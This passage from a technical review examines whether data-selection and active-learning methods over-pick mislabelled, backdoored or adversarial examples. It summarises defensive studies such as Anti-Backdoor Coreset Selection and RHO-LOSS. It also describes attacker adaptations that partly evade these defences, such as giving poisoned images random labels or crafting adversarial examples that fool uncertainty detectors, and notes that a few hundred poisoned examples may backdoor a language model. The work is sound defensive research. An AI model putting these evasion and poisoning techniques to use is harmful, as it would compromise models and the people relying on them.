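The impossible examples in this pool included more real errors. One WANLI pair was labelled as if the first sentence implied the second, but the first was about students who think they must take the lead and the second was about students who think they must follow it. Impossible examples from ANLI had fewer such errors and more often required difficult reasoning, such as working out someone's age from a date of birth.

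Snijders and colleagues also trained models on sets of 4,000 examples chosen by difficulty. Accuracy on SNLI was 34% with only hard and impossible examples, about the level of guessing among three labels, and 86% with easy and medium ones. On ANLI, the hardest test, a mixture of medium and hard examples did best, at 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for easy and medium ones, so discarding all the hard examples would have slightly reduced accuracy.

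### Wrong labels and difficulty scores

Difficulty selection has a more direct problem, because its usual scores measure disagreement with the label. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) studied two of them, EL2N and GraNd, on CIFAR-10. The lowest-scoring images were simple, typical views of each class, while the highest-scoring ones were blurrier or had strange angles or unexpected backgrounds. With half of the dataset discarded, only scores that used the label did significantly better than random selection. Using the label therefore makes these scores useful but also exposes them to wrong labels.

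A 2023 replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, confirmed most of the original results, but not those for GraNd scores computed before any training. The timing of a score also affects how it ranks mislabelled examples. Xia and colleagues explain that neural networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. A mislabelled example therefore usually has a high loss early in training, but once the model has memorised its label, the loss can be as low as that of a correctly labelled example.

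*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that the examples with the highest loss or gradient were "overwhelmingly" those with corrupted labels. *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives exact shares of mislabelled examples for several selectors. The experiments used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. About 18% of the labels are wrong in one set, and about 40% are wrong in another, which uses the worst label for each image. The selectors scored the images after ten epochs of training and kept 20% of them.

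| Selector | Wrong labels selected, 18% in pool | E | Wrong labels selected, 40% in pool | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraNd | 67.5% | 3.8 | 91.5% | 2.3 |
| Margin | 29.7% | 1.7 | 54.6% | 1.4 |
| k-center greedy | 19.0% | 1.1 | 40.0% | 1.0 |
| Forgetting | 17.0% | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.9 |
| Small loss | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.02 |

GraNd kept about 75% of the wrong labels in the first pool but only 20% of the images. In the second pool, E could not exceed 2.5, so 2.3 is close to the maximum.

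Margin selection over-selected wrong labels even though its formula doesn't use labels. One likely reason is that people made these errors, and people tend to mislabel images that also confuse models. The model had also trained on the wrong labels for ten epochs, which could have made it less sure about those images. If the errors were spread randomly across images and the scoring model hadn't trained on them, margin selection should have an E close to 1.

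The forgetting result follows from how the score is defined. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni et al., 2018) counts an example as forgotten only if the model had already got it right, so an example with a wrong label that the model has not yet fitted does not count. Longer training could give a different result, because the model would have time to fit some of the wrong labels and then forget them.

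Selecting too many mislabelled examples can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Park and colleagues trained classifiers on these small subsets using SOP+, a method that corrects suspected label errors during training. With the 18% noise, the classifier reached 87.5% accuracy on a random subset and 24.2% on the GraNd subset. Small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss, reached 77.6%. Its labels were almost all correct, but the images were too easy for the model to learn much from them.

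More recent results support this pattern. *Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared many selectors on CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes and about 40% wrong labels, without correcting any labels. The results below are for models trained after discarding 70% of the data.

| Selector | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, about 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 69.7% | 45.9% |
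| Margin | 56.7% | 10.6% |
| GraNd | 46.2% | 14.7% |
| Forgetting | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Small loss | 55.7% | 49.8% |

With correct labels, every selector in the table did worse than random sampling, so label noise is not the only reason that GraNd and margin selection fail on small budgets. But noise widened the gap between margin selection and random sampling from 13 percentage points to 35, and it made forgetting and small-loss selection do better than random sampling.

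### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

Mindermann and colleagues propose a score that keeps the advantages of high-loss selection while avoiding most wrong labels. Their method, RHO-LOSS, first trains a small model on a separate holdout set. It then scores each candidate by its reducible loss:

reducible loss = current model's loss − holdout model's loss

If the holdout model also does badly on an example, a model probably cannot learn to predict that example's label from similar data. The illustrative figures below show how accounting for this changes the ranking.

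| Candidate | Current loss | Holdout loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Useful, not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Wrong label | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Isolated outlier | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

High-loss selection would take the wrong label first. RHO-LOSS takes the useful example.

On Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing images from the web with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS reached the target accuracy in one-eighteenth as many training steps as random selection, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. It worked even with a weak holdout model. A single one that was only 62% accurate was used for 40 training runs across five types of network.

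The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps, because the method must score many candidates that it does not use. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that scoring a candidate takes up to a third as much computation as training on it. If the method keeps one candidate in ten, each step therefore takes up to 4.3 times as much computation as usual, and the eighteenfold saving shrinks to about fourfold. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested the method on language models, also lists the computation needed to train the holdout model and run it once over the whole training set.

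RHO-LOSS is also limited by its holdout set. A rare but useful example may have a high holdout loss only because the holdout set contains nothing like it. The method can also miss systematic errors. If online shops consistently mislabel one style of jacket, the holdout model can learn the same mistake, and those examples will look learnable. Mindermann and colleagues trained their Clothing-1M holdout model on a tenth of the same noisy data, so it may well have learned some such errors.

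### Choosing labels that improve predictions

Active learning has no label from which to calculate a loss, so the equivalent fix has to use the model's predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that BALD fails because it rewards any information about the model's parameters, including information irrelevant to the inputs the model will have to handle. In their mathematical example, a model needs to make predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but it can take measurements at points farther and farther away. As the distances and the number of measurements grow, the BALD score goes to infinity, while the information gained about the predictions goes to zero.

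A larger pool can make this worse, since it is likely to contain more obscure inputs. In one of their experiments, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same distribution. Farthest-first selection has a similar problem, since it is also more likely to find an extreme example in a larger pool.

Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

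EPIG(x) = average over x\* and y of (H[y\* given x\*] − H[y\* given x\*, x and y])

Here x is the candidate and y is its unknown label. The input x\* is a random example of what the model will need to handle, and y\* is its label. The formula measures the expected reduction in the model's uncertainty about y\* from learning y. An isolated input scores low because its label reveals little about typical inputs. A question with an unpredictable answer also scores low, as long as the model already treats the answer as unpredictable.

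EPIG often led to more accurate models than BALD, and its advantage was largest when much of the pool was irrelevant to the task. However, the developer has to supply the target inputs. If they come from the pool, collective outliers that make up 30% of the pool will also make up about 30% of the targets. Bickford Smith and colleagues still found that taking targets from the pool can work well compared with BALD.

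*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea behind EPIG to work by David MacKay in 1992, and proposes a variant that discounts information about the parameters that is irrelevant to a given test set. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG does not consider whether a new label would help to set the model's hyperparameters, which control its general behaviour, so it can undervalue examples that would help in this way.

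### Correcting labels and tracking loss over time

Avoiding wrong labels matters less if training can correct them. Park and colleagues designed Prune4ReL for use with relabelling methods such as SOP+, which adjust a suspicious label when the model is confident about similar examples. Prune4ReL gives each example in the pool a neighbourhood confidence, which is the total confidence of its selected neighbours, weighted by similarity. It builds a subset that raises this confidence across the pool, but further increases count for less once an example has enough confident neighbours.

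In the CIFAR-10N test with 18% noise, 17% of the labels that Prune4ReL selected were wrong, about the same as for forgetting. But SOP+ corrected 90.3% of them, compared with 61.7% for forgetting and 75.2% for k-center greedy. This left about 1.6% of the selected labels wrong for Prune4ReL, 6.5% for forgetting and 4.7% for k-center greedy. E does not reflect this difference, since it was close to 1 for all three. The benefit depends on the correction step. In the 2026 comparison without relabelling, Prune4ReL did about as well as random sampling at the same 70% pruning level.

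*Beyond Loss Values* introduces AlignPrune, which evaluates examples by how their loss changes instead of how large it is. For each example, AlignPrune records the loss over the last 25 epochs and calculates the correlation between these values and the average loss on a small reference set of correctly labelled examples. It works with dynamic pruning, which chooses a new subset in each epoch, so an early mistake can be corrected later.

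Suppose the average reference loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. A hard but correctly labelled example with losses of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 1 with the reference, even though its loss is always twice as high. A mislabelled example with losses of 4, 5, 4 and 5 has a correlation of about −0.45. A method that kept the examples with the highest loss would favour the mislabelled one, while AlignPrune keeps the correctly labelled one.

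On CIFAR-100N, which contains real label errors, adding AlignPrune to the dynamic pruning method InfoBatch raised accuracy from 56.0% to 60.7% when half of the data was pruned. The retained data also contained a smaller share of wrong labels. Performance held up in most tests with as few as ten reference images, and with up to 30% wrong labels in a larger reference set. At 40% wrong labels, it dropped by about three percentage points. The average gain on two larger web datasets was only 0.5 points, so AlignPrune may help less outside small benchmarks.

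If the model learns a correct example unusually late, the example's loss could still correlate poorly with the reference loss, since it would stay flat while the reference loss fell. Xia and colleagues address a similar problem by letting training select large-loss examples that it has rarely selected before. The label is probably correct if the loss then falls, and more likely to be wrong if the loss stays high.

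### Irrelevant classes in the pool

Some pools contain clear, learnable examples that have nothing to do with the task. A developer training a classifier for dog breeds might collect images from the web and find that most of them don't show dogs. A standard classifier must assign every image to a breed, so it may be uncertain about a picture of a chair, and uncertainty selection may then send that picture to an annotator.

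*Meta-Query-Net* (2022) calls the resulting trade-off the purity-informativeness dilemma. Purity is the share of selected examples that belong to the relevant classes. A selector can raise it by choosing images that clearly show dogs, but the model may already classify those correctly. Its method, MQ-Net, trains a small additional network to combine purity and informativeness scores, and adjusts the balance between them as training continues.

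Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias (2023), in *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*, found a simpler approach that outperformed MQ-Net and other specialised methods. When annotators find an irrelevant image, they label it "outlier", and the classifier learns this as an extra class. After a few rounds, the classifier can recognise many irrelevant images with confidence, so standard uncertainty-based selectors stop choosing them.

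The researchers tested this with 25 dog breeds and irrelevant images from 700 other classes. The pool had 12,500 dog images and up to 112,500 irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant share ranged from zero to 90%. With the extra class, standard selectors that had failed in earlier studies became competitive. Explicitly filtering out predicted outliers helped less as the selector improved. The full method also used groups of five classifiers and trained on the unlabelled images, so the extra class does not account for all of the improvement.

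This solution relies on annotators recognising what does not belong. They can easily spot a chair in a set of dogs, but they would have no reason to reject a question about the words on a car, because it has an ordinary answer. For such questions, Karamcheti and colleagues suggest redrawing the dataset map after each round, using the labels collected so far, and training a classifier to predict which of the remaining examples the model could learn.

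## Are ordinary backdoored examples picked more often?

Uncertainty selection usually picks ordinary backdoored examples less often than clean ones if the scoring model has already trained on the backdoored examples. "Ordinary" means the attacker didn't design the examples with the selector in mind. Models tend to learn triggers quickly and become confident about examples that contain them. The selected data can still contain enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to work. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to active learning, where the model may never have seen the trigger.

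### Why models learn triggers early

Dirty-label backdoored images are mislabelled, but they may score lower than ordinary label errors under the difficulty methods that over-select wrong labels. Backdoored images share a trigger that goes with the same label each time, so a model can fit all of them by learning one simple rule. Ordinary label errors have little in common, and the model has to memorise them more or less one by one.

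Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, were the first to show this across many kinds of attack. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained an image classifier on the resulting dataset. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It also fell faster for stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates.

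An earlier paper reported that networks are more accurate on clean examples early in training. Li and colleagues note that this paper covered only simple BadNets attacks, and in their test the loss on BadNets images fell quickly too. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid fast learning, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or require many more poisoned examples.

The figures below illustrate what happens to the scores for a ship photograph that contains a trigger and has the label "airplane".

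| Stage of training | Ship | Airplane | Truck | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger not yet learned | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| Trigger partly learned | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Trigger learned | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The loss falls throughout, but the entropy rises before it falls, because for a while the ship and the trigger suggest different labels. An uncertainty score taken during that short period could favour the poisoned image, but one taken a few epochs later would rank it near the bottom.

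Li and colleagues found that simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss early in training doesn't work well as a defence. The loss on poisoned examples drops quickly on average, but some still have a high loss, and two of the attacks could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If training continues beyond about 20 epochs, many clean examples have a low loss as well.

Anti-Backdoor Learning first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned examples falls too fast for this correction to hold it there. After 20 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn them. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%. In a test with BadNets,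 the isolated set contained many clean images when the researchers left out the step that pushes the loss back up.

*DLP* (2024) uses query strategies from active learning to find the most predictable examples in a poisoned dataset, which it treats as poisoned, and the most challenging ones, which it treats as clean.

### Uncertainty scores from a single epoch

Zhao and Wressnegger directly tested how much poisoned data common selection methods keep. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with Blend, an attack that overlays a faint picture on each image, and trained a ResNet-18 classifier on all the data. They then selected coresets of different sizes and repeated each selection five times.

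They report that coresets chosen by entropy, margin or least confidence contained less than 5% poison, so E was below 1. However, both the amount of poison and the attack success rate varied considerably between runs.

Another of their experiments seems to contradict this. The researchers calculated the same three scores after each epoch and selected 40% of the data each time. Some epochs gave a coreset with few poisoned images, but more often it contained many. The problem got worse towards the end of training, as the difference in uncertainty between clean and poisoned images shrank.

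The two findings are compatible, because a coreset can have an E below 1 and still contain many poisoned images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 5% poisoning rate means 2,500 poisoned ones. Suppose that late in training, the model's predictions still have high entropy for 7,500 images, all of them clean, and similarly low entropy for the other 42,500. A 40% coreset has 20,000 images. Uncertainty selection takes the 7,500 high-entropy images first, then takes 12,500 from the low-entropy group, where small differences in entropy are mostly noise. If it picks from that group more or less at random, it takes about 735 poisoned images, which is 3.7% of the coreset and gives an E of 0.74.

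A coreset of 20,000 images holds fewer than 100 poisoned images only if less than 0.5% of it is poisoned, which requires an E below 0.1. A mild preference for clean data therefore protects poorly against attacks that need only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

Budget size also matters. In this example, a 15% budget would include no poison, because the uncertain images alone would fill it. Uncertainty selection should be safest with small budgets, as long as the model has fully learned the trigger.

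### Scores that use the label, the boundary or distance

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested three difficulty scores, Forgetting, GraNd and EL2N, on the Blend dataset. These varied less between runs than the uncertainty scores. Forgetting and EL2N combine information from several epochs, and GraNd uses random initialisations, both of which reduce the effect of chance in a single training run.

Only EL2N seemed robust. Models trained on its coresets had high accuracy and an attack success rate of 2% to 6%, even though a noticeable share of the coreset was still poisoned. Calculating the EL2N score from one epoch at a time worked much less well.

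EL2N failed against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Models learn this trigger more slowly than a visible pattern, which probably explains the failure because EL2N measures disagreement with the given label. A warped ship labelled "airplane" gets a high score in each epoch until the model learns the warping, as any mislabelled ship would.

The researchers rejected three other selectors after testing them on Blend:

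- k-center greedy, the farthest-first method.
- DeepFool, which looks for images close to the boundary between two classes.
- Glister, which looks for examples that should improve performance on held-out data.

Their coresets were unstable, kept too much poison or produced less accurate models. Zhao and Wressnegger cite k-center greedy as an example of how trying to cover the whole dataset makes selecting poison more likely. A faint overlay like Blend's may leave each poisoned image close to its clean original, so nothing in the method would exclude it.

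### Adding up entropy across epochs

Since scores from a single epoch are unreliable, Zhao and Wressnegger add them up. Their cumulative entropy score, CENT, is the average entropy of an example over T epochs:

CENT(x) = (1/T) Σₜ normalise(Hₜ(x))

Here Hₜ(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction for example x after epoch t. Normalising rescales each epoch's entropies so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest 1. Without this, the early epochs, when entropy is high for almost every example, would dominate the average.

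The illustrative values below show why this helps.

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | CENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Easy, clean | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Hard, clean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

By the fourth epoch, the backdoored image and the easy clean one have the same entropy. The backdoored image still has the lower average because the model learned it sooner. The selector takes the examples with the highest averages, so it would choose the hard clean image first and the backdoored one last.

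On the Blend dataset, cumulative entropy and a cumulative version of margin left almost no poison in the coreset, but a cumulative version of least confidence still left a lot. Cumulative entropy also produced the most accurate models of the three. Against WaNet, however, cumulative entropy was not enough by itself. It greatly weakened the backdoor with a budget of 40%, but the attack success rate was still fairly high at 50%.

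### Making uncertain images more uncertain

The full method, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection, therefore adds an unlearning step. It first trains the model on the whole poisoned dataset for ten epochs. The selection phase then lasts another 40 epochs, each with three steps:

1. The model trains on the whole dataset.
2. The method finds the images with above-average entropy and trains the model to be less sure about them.
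3. It recalculates the entropy of every image and adds the result to the running total.

The second step uses an average calculated only from correctly classified images, but it applies to every image above that average. It replaces these images' labels with nearly even probabilities to make the model less sure about them. With ten classes and the researchers' settings, the target is 0.19 for the labelled class and 0.09 for each of the other nine, which gives an entropy of 2.27, close to the maximum of 2.30. A penalty on large parameter changes limits how much the model forgets.

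Most high-entropy images are clean, so this step pushes clean images further from the poisoned ones. But it would also raise the score of any poisoned image that the model had not yet learned. The ten initial epochs reduce this risk by giving the model time to learn the trigger, and a shorter initial phase left more of the backdoor in place.

The method also sets its own budget, which is the number of images whose cumulative entropy is above a threshold calculated during the first ten epochs. A model then trains from scratch on the selected images. The results for CIFAR-10 are below. E and the number of poisoned images left from the original 2,500 follow from the coreset sizes and poisoning rates that Zhao and Wressnegger report.

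| Attack | Trigger | Coreset size | Poison in coreset | E | Poisoned images left | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small coloured square | 54.5% | 0.00% | 0 | About 0 | 1.0% |
| Blend | Faint picture over the image | 53.9% | 0.00% | 0 | About 0 | 0.8% |
| CLB | Pattern on correctly labelled images | 54.5% | 0.00% | 0 | About 0 | 0.9% |
| ISSBA | Different invisible pattern for each image | 54.0% | 0.00% | 0 | About 0 | 1.2% |
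| IAB | Different pattern for each image | 54.9% | 0.01% | 0.002 | About 3 | 1.2% |
| LF | Smooth pattern with no sharp edges | 54.9% | 0.19% | 0.04 | About 50 | 3.0% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 57.8% | 0.20% | 0.04 | About 60 | 0.9% |
| A-Blend | Overlay with parts missing | 56.0% | 0.54% | 0.11 | About 150 | 5.7% |

A random coreset of similar size would contain about 1,350 poisoned images. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. An attack success rate of around 1% may not mean a backdoor remains, since even a clean classifier sometimes misclassifies an image as the target class. The worst result was for A-Blend, an attack designed to evade detectors that look for poison in feature space.

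Models trained on these coresets averaged 94.4% accuracy, the same as models trained on all of the data, and had an average attack success rate of 1.8%. Harvey, the best of the earlier defences in the comparison, had an average attack success rate of 15.3% and failed against A-Blend. Anti-Backdoor Learning averaged 25.6%, much worse than in its original tests, and its results against some attacks varied greatly from run to run.

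Selecting a coreset is easier than separating all the poisoned data from all the clean data, as most earlier defences try to do. The Blend coreset left out about 20,600 clean images along with the 2,500 poisoned ones. That many false alarms would be very poor for a detector, but the model could do without the discarded clean images, which were mostly easy ones.

The selector is unlikely to have avoided poison merely by avoiding the attacker's target class, because the method also worked when there was no single target class. In one test, each poisoned image was labeled as the next class in the list, and the attack success rate for Blend was still only 1.9%.

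The method was less consistent on text. On a sentiment classifier, the attack success rate was 4.9% when the trigger was a rare word and 12.7% when it was a particular sentence structure.

CIFAR-10 is also a curated dataset with few label errors, so these experiments don't show what else a high-entropy coreset would contain if it were drawn from a messier pool. Margin selection over-selected mislabeled examples in the CIFAR-10N tests, and selecting images that stay uncertain could do the same. A developer might then remove most of the backdoored examples but increase the share of ordinary label errors.

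### When the model learns the trigger slowly

All of this depends on the model learning the trigger sooner than it learns most clean examples. With less poison, the model has fewer chances to learn the trigger, and if only one image is poisoned, the trigger is no easier to learn than any other odd detail. When Zhao and Wressnegger reduced the poisoning rate from 5% to 1%, the losses on clean and poisoned images differed less in the early epochs, and the coreset was slightly more likely to include some poison, but the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

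But 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and much lower rates are realistic. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly depends on dataset size, so a few hundred could be enough to backdoor a language model trained on a pool of many millions. The CIFAR-10 results do not show whether a model would learn such rare poison early enough for its entropy to stand out.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested attackers who know about the method and try to keep the model uncertain. Most of these attempts had little effect:

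- **Poisoning the hardest images.** When the attacker put the trigger on the images with the highest cumulative entropy, the attack success rate was 1.3% to 11.7%, depending on the attack. A more thorough search for hard images did no better in tests with Blend and WaNet, with a highest rate of 3.2%.
- **Mixing triggers.** When each poisoned image had one of four triggers at random, the model learned them more slowly, but no trigger worked more than about 2% of the time.
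- **Poisoning a single class.** When all the poisoned images came from one class, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the average success rate was below 5%.
- **Removing the easy images.** When the attacker released only the most informative half of CIFAR-10 and poisoned that, the method kept about 76% of it. The attack success rate was at most 4.4%, but accuracy fell by one to two percentage points.

Giving some of the poisoned images random labels was more effective. The trigger then predicts the target class less reliably, so the model takes longer to become confident. In tests with Blend, the poisoned images often had higher average entropy than the clean ones during the first 30 epochs, the reverse of the usual pattern.

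Giving more of the poisoned images random labels also weakens the backdoor. For IAB, the attack success rate without a defence was 99% when a tenth of the poisoned images had random labels, and 71% when half of them did. After coreset selection, the rates were 6% and 30%, so the weaker attack did better against the defence. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a strong backdoor is easy to learn, but it also means that a moderately strong one can partly survive selection.

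### Active learning before the model has seen the trigger

In active learning, the model scores images it has not trained on. If the first labelled set is clean, the model has not learned to predict a label confidently from the trigger, so any preference for or against poisoned images depends on how the trigger changes an image.

A small square in the corner may barely affect the prediction, so the entropy would be about the same as for the clean version and E would be close to 1. A trigger that hides part of the object could make the model less certain and raise E above 1. Attackers can also design poison to produce uncertain predictions from a model that hasn't been trained on it, as Zhi and colleagues did.

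The preference should change once some poisoned images enter the training set. Suppose 1% of the pool is poisoned and the selector picks 1,000 images per round. With an E of 1, it picks about ten poisoned images per round, so the training set contains 50 to 100 after five to ten rounds. That was enough for some of the attacks Li and colleagues studied. If the model has learned the trigger by then, it should become confident about the remaining poisoned images, and the selector should pick fewer of them. E would then fall in later rounds, but only after the model had learned the backdoor.

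An ordinary dirty-label attack works in active learning only if the attacker can also influence the labels. An honest annotator will label a ship with a small square in the corner "ship". If triggered images come from many classes and all get correct labels, the model learns that the trigger doesn't predict the class. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by putting the trigger only on images that belong to the target class.

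### Poisoning before and after selection

In the master's thesis *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Delft University of Technology), Mendez (2025) tested backdoors on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10, with up to 15 rounds of selection.

Most of Mendez's thesis doesn't show whether selectors prefer poisoned data, because the trigger was added after selection, which made the poison's survival rate 100% by design. The selector was always least confidence. The abstract links the highest attack success rates to "certainty-based sampling", which means adding the trigger to the selected images that the model was most confident about.

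The high success rate of certainty-based selection may also partly reflect damage to the model. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet model, 5% of the selected images received a trigger. The attack success rate was 93% when these were the most confidently classified images, 11% when they were chosen at random and 5% when they were the least confidently classified. But choosing the most confidently classified images also reduced accuracy on clean images by about 20 percentage points. The damaged model may have assigned too many images to the target class, with or without the trigger, which would raise the measured success rate.

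One experiment did poison the pool before selection. Mendez compared this with poisoning the selected images afterwards, using a small convolutional network and 1,500 new images per round. The triggers were WaNet and LIRA, which adds a faint pattern. The table gives the final attack success rates with 1% poison.

| Dataset | Trigger | Poison added before selection | Poison added after selection |
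|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIRA | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 51.0% | 89.3% |

Mendez suggests that the selector may not pick the poisoned images when they are in the pool. The 1% applies to the whole pool in one version and to the selected images in the other, so with an E of 1, both would train on an average of 15 poisoned images per round. We would expect the lower success rates if least confidence selected fewer than that.

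The accuracy results make this less certain. In all six comparisons, accuracy on clean images fell more when the pool was poisoned than when the poison was added after selection. With LIRA on GTSRB, for example, it fell by 21 percentage points, compared with 11. Training on fewer poisoned images would not normally reduce accuracy more, so the two versions may have differed in some other way. Mendez measured attack success but did not count the poisoned images in each batch, so the experiment cannot show whether E was above or below 1.

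## Are adversarial examples and poisons without a trigger picked more often?

Adversarial examples often score as uncertain or unusual under the model they fool, so novelty-seeking methods should tend to over-select them. But if an attacker pushes an example further into the wrong class, the model can classify it with high confidence, and uncertainty selection would then not pick it. It is harder to predict whether poisons without a trigger will be selected, because the same poison can be isolated in one feature space and ordinary in another. The evidence on both is indirect, because researchers have measured scores, detection rates and accuracy, but not how many of these examples a selector takes from a mixed pool.

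### Just across the boundary or far beyond it

Many attacks alter an image in small steps until the model's answer changes. The attacker can stop there or keep going. The illustrative figures below are for a photograph of a cat.

| Version of the photograph | Cat | Dog | Horse | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Just across the boundary | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
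| Far beyond the boundary | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.11 |

Uncertainty selection would choose the second version early. It would rank the third below even the original, although the model is wrong about it.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in real attacks in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Their uncertainty score is the variance of 50 predictions from randomised versions of a network, so, like BALD, it measures disagreement between them. They also used features from the last hidden layer to estimate density, which is how close an image lies to training images of its predicted class. Coverage selection uses a criterion similar to low density.

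The table shows how often each attack on CIFAR-10 raised an image's uncertainty or lowered its density, compared with the original image.

| Attack | What it does | Uncertainty rose | Density fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Changes all the pixels in one step | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A | Takes small steps and stops at the boundary | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM-B | Takes small steps and continues well past it | 4.0% | 98.8% |
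| JSMA | Changes a few influential pixels | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| C&W | Searches for a change to as few pixels as possible | 92.9% | 92.4% |

BIM-A and BIM-B are the same attack with different stopping points. Running the attack longer almost eliminated the rise in uncertainty but left nearly all the images in low-density regions, so an uncertainty selector could skip the same images that a coverage selector would pick.

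These percentages compare each image with its own original instead of with the rest of a pool, so they aren't survival rates. Feinman and colleagues also attacked only images that the model had classified correctly. The model misclassified about 17% of the clean test images, and it was probably uncertain about many of those too. In a real pool, these misclassified images would compete with the adversarial examples for places in the budget.

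### Attackers can change the signals

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested whether these signals would work as a defence. The density signal failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker did not try to evade it, and 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the original image. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with another version of the same attack. Carlini and Wagner used a more accurate network and a version of the attack that minimises the overall size of the change instead of the number of pixels changed. Either could explain the difference. A coverage selector using these features would be unlikely to favour Carlini and Wagner's examples.

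The uncertainty signal did better, detecting 95% of ordinary adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST. But when Carlini and Wagner designed examples to fool many randomised versions of the network at once, 98% escaped detection. On CIFAR-10, this required changes about five times as large, but they were still too small for people to see.

Later work suggests that better estimates of uncertainty do not solve the problem. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith, 2018) examined why mutual information, the quantity behind BALD, seems to detect adversarial examples well. It also found failures in the dropout method that Feinman and colleagues used to estimate uncertainty. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found that even fairly simple attacks worked against Bayesian networks, which average over many possible settings of a model's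 parameters. The attacks also worked on networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but unusually thorough way to do this averaging.

An attacker who wants an example to enter a training set may prefer to raise the model's uncertainty, which may be easier than lowering it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small changes to images of handwritten digits raised the entropy of the model's predictions, while lowering entropy proved harder. However, the two tests used different images. The attempts to lower entropy used only notMNIST, a set of letters that the digit classifier had not trained on.

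### Surprise as a way to choose tests

Software testers face a similar selection problem when they have far more unlabelled inputs than people can check and want to find the ones a model gets wrong. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed scoring each input by how much the model's internal activity differs from its activity on the training data.

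The likelihood version of the score is the negative logarithm of the input's estimated density, so rarer activity gets a higher score. The distance version is a ratio:

surprise = a / b

Here a is the distance from the input to the nearest training example that the model puts in the same class, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest training example in any other class. If a is 3 and b is 10, the surprise is 0.3. If a rises to 12, the surprise is 1.2, and the input is farther from the nearest example in its predicted class than that example is from any other class.

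Kim and colleagues use AUC to measure how well surprise separates adversarial images from normal ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image has a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% means surprise does not separate them. For the distance version of surprise, computed from all of the network's neurons, the AUC was 97% to 99% on MNIST and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

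Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, adversarial images are rare, and a selector keeps the most surprising 10% of the pool. An AUC of 72% would then give an E of about 3, and an AUC of 93% an E of about 8. These estimates are rough because real scores may not follow bell curves, and E depends heavily on the shape of the upper tail.

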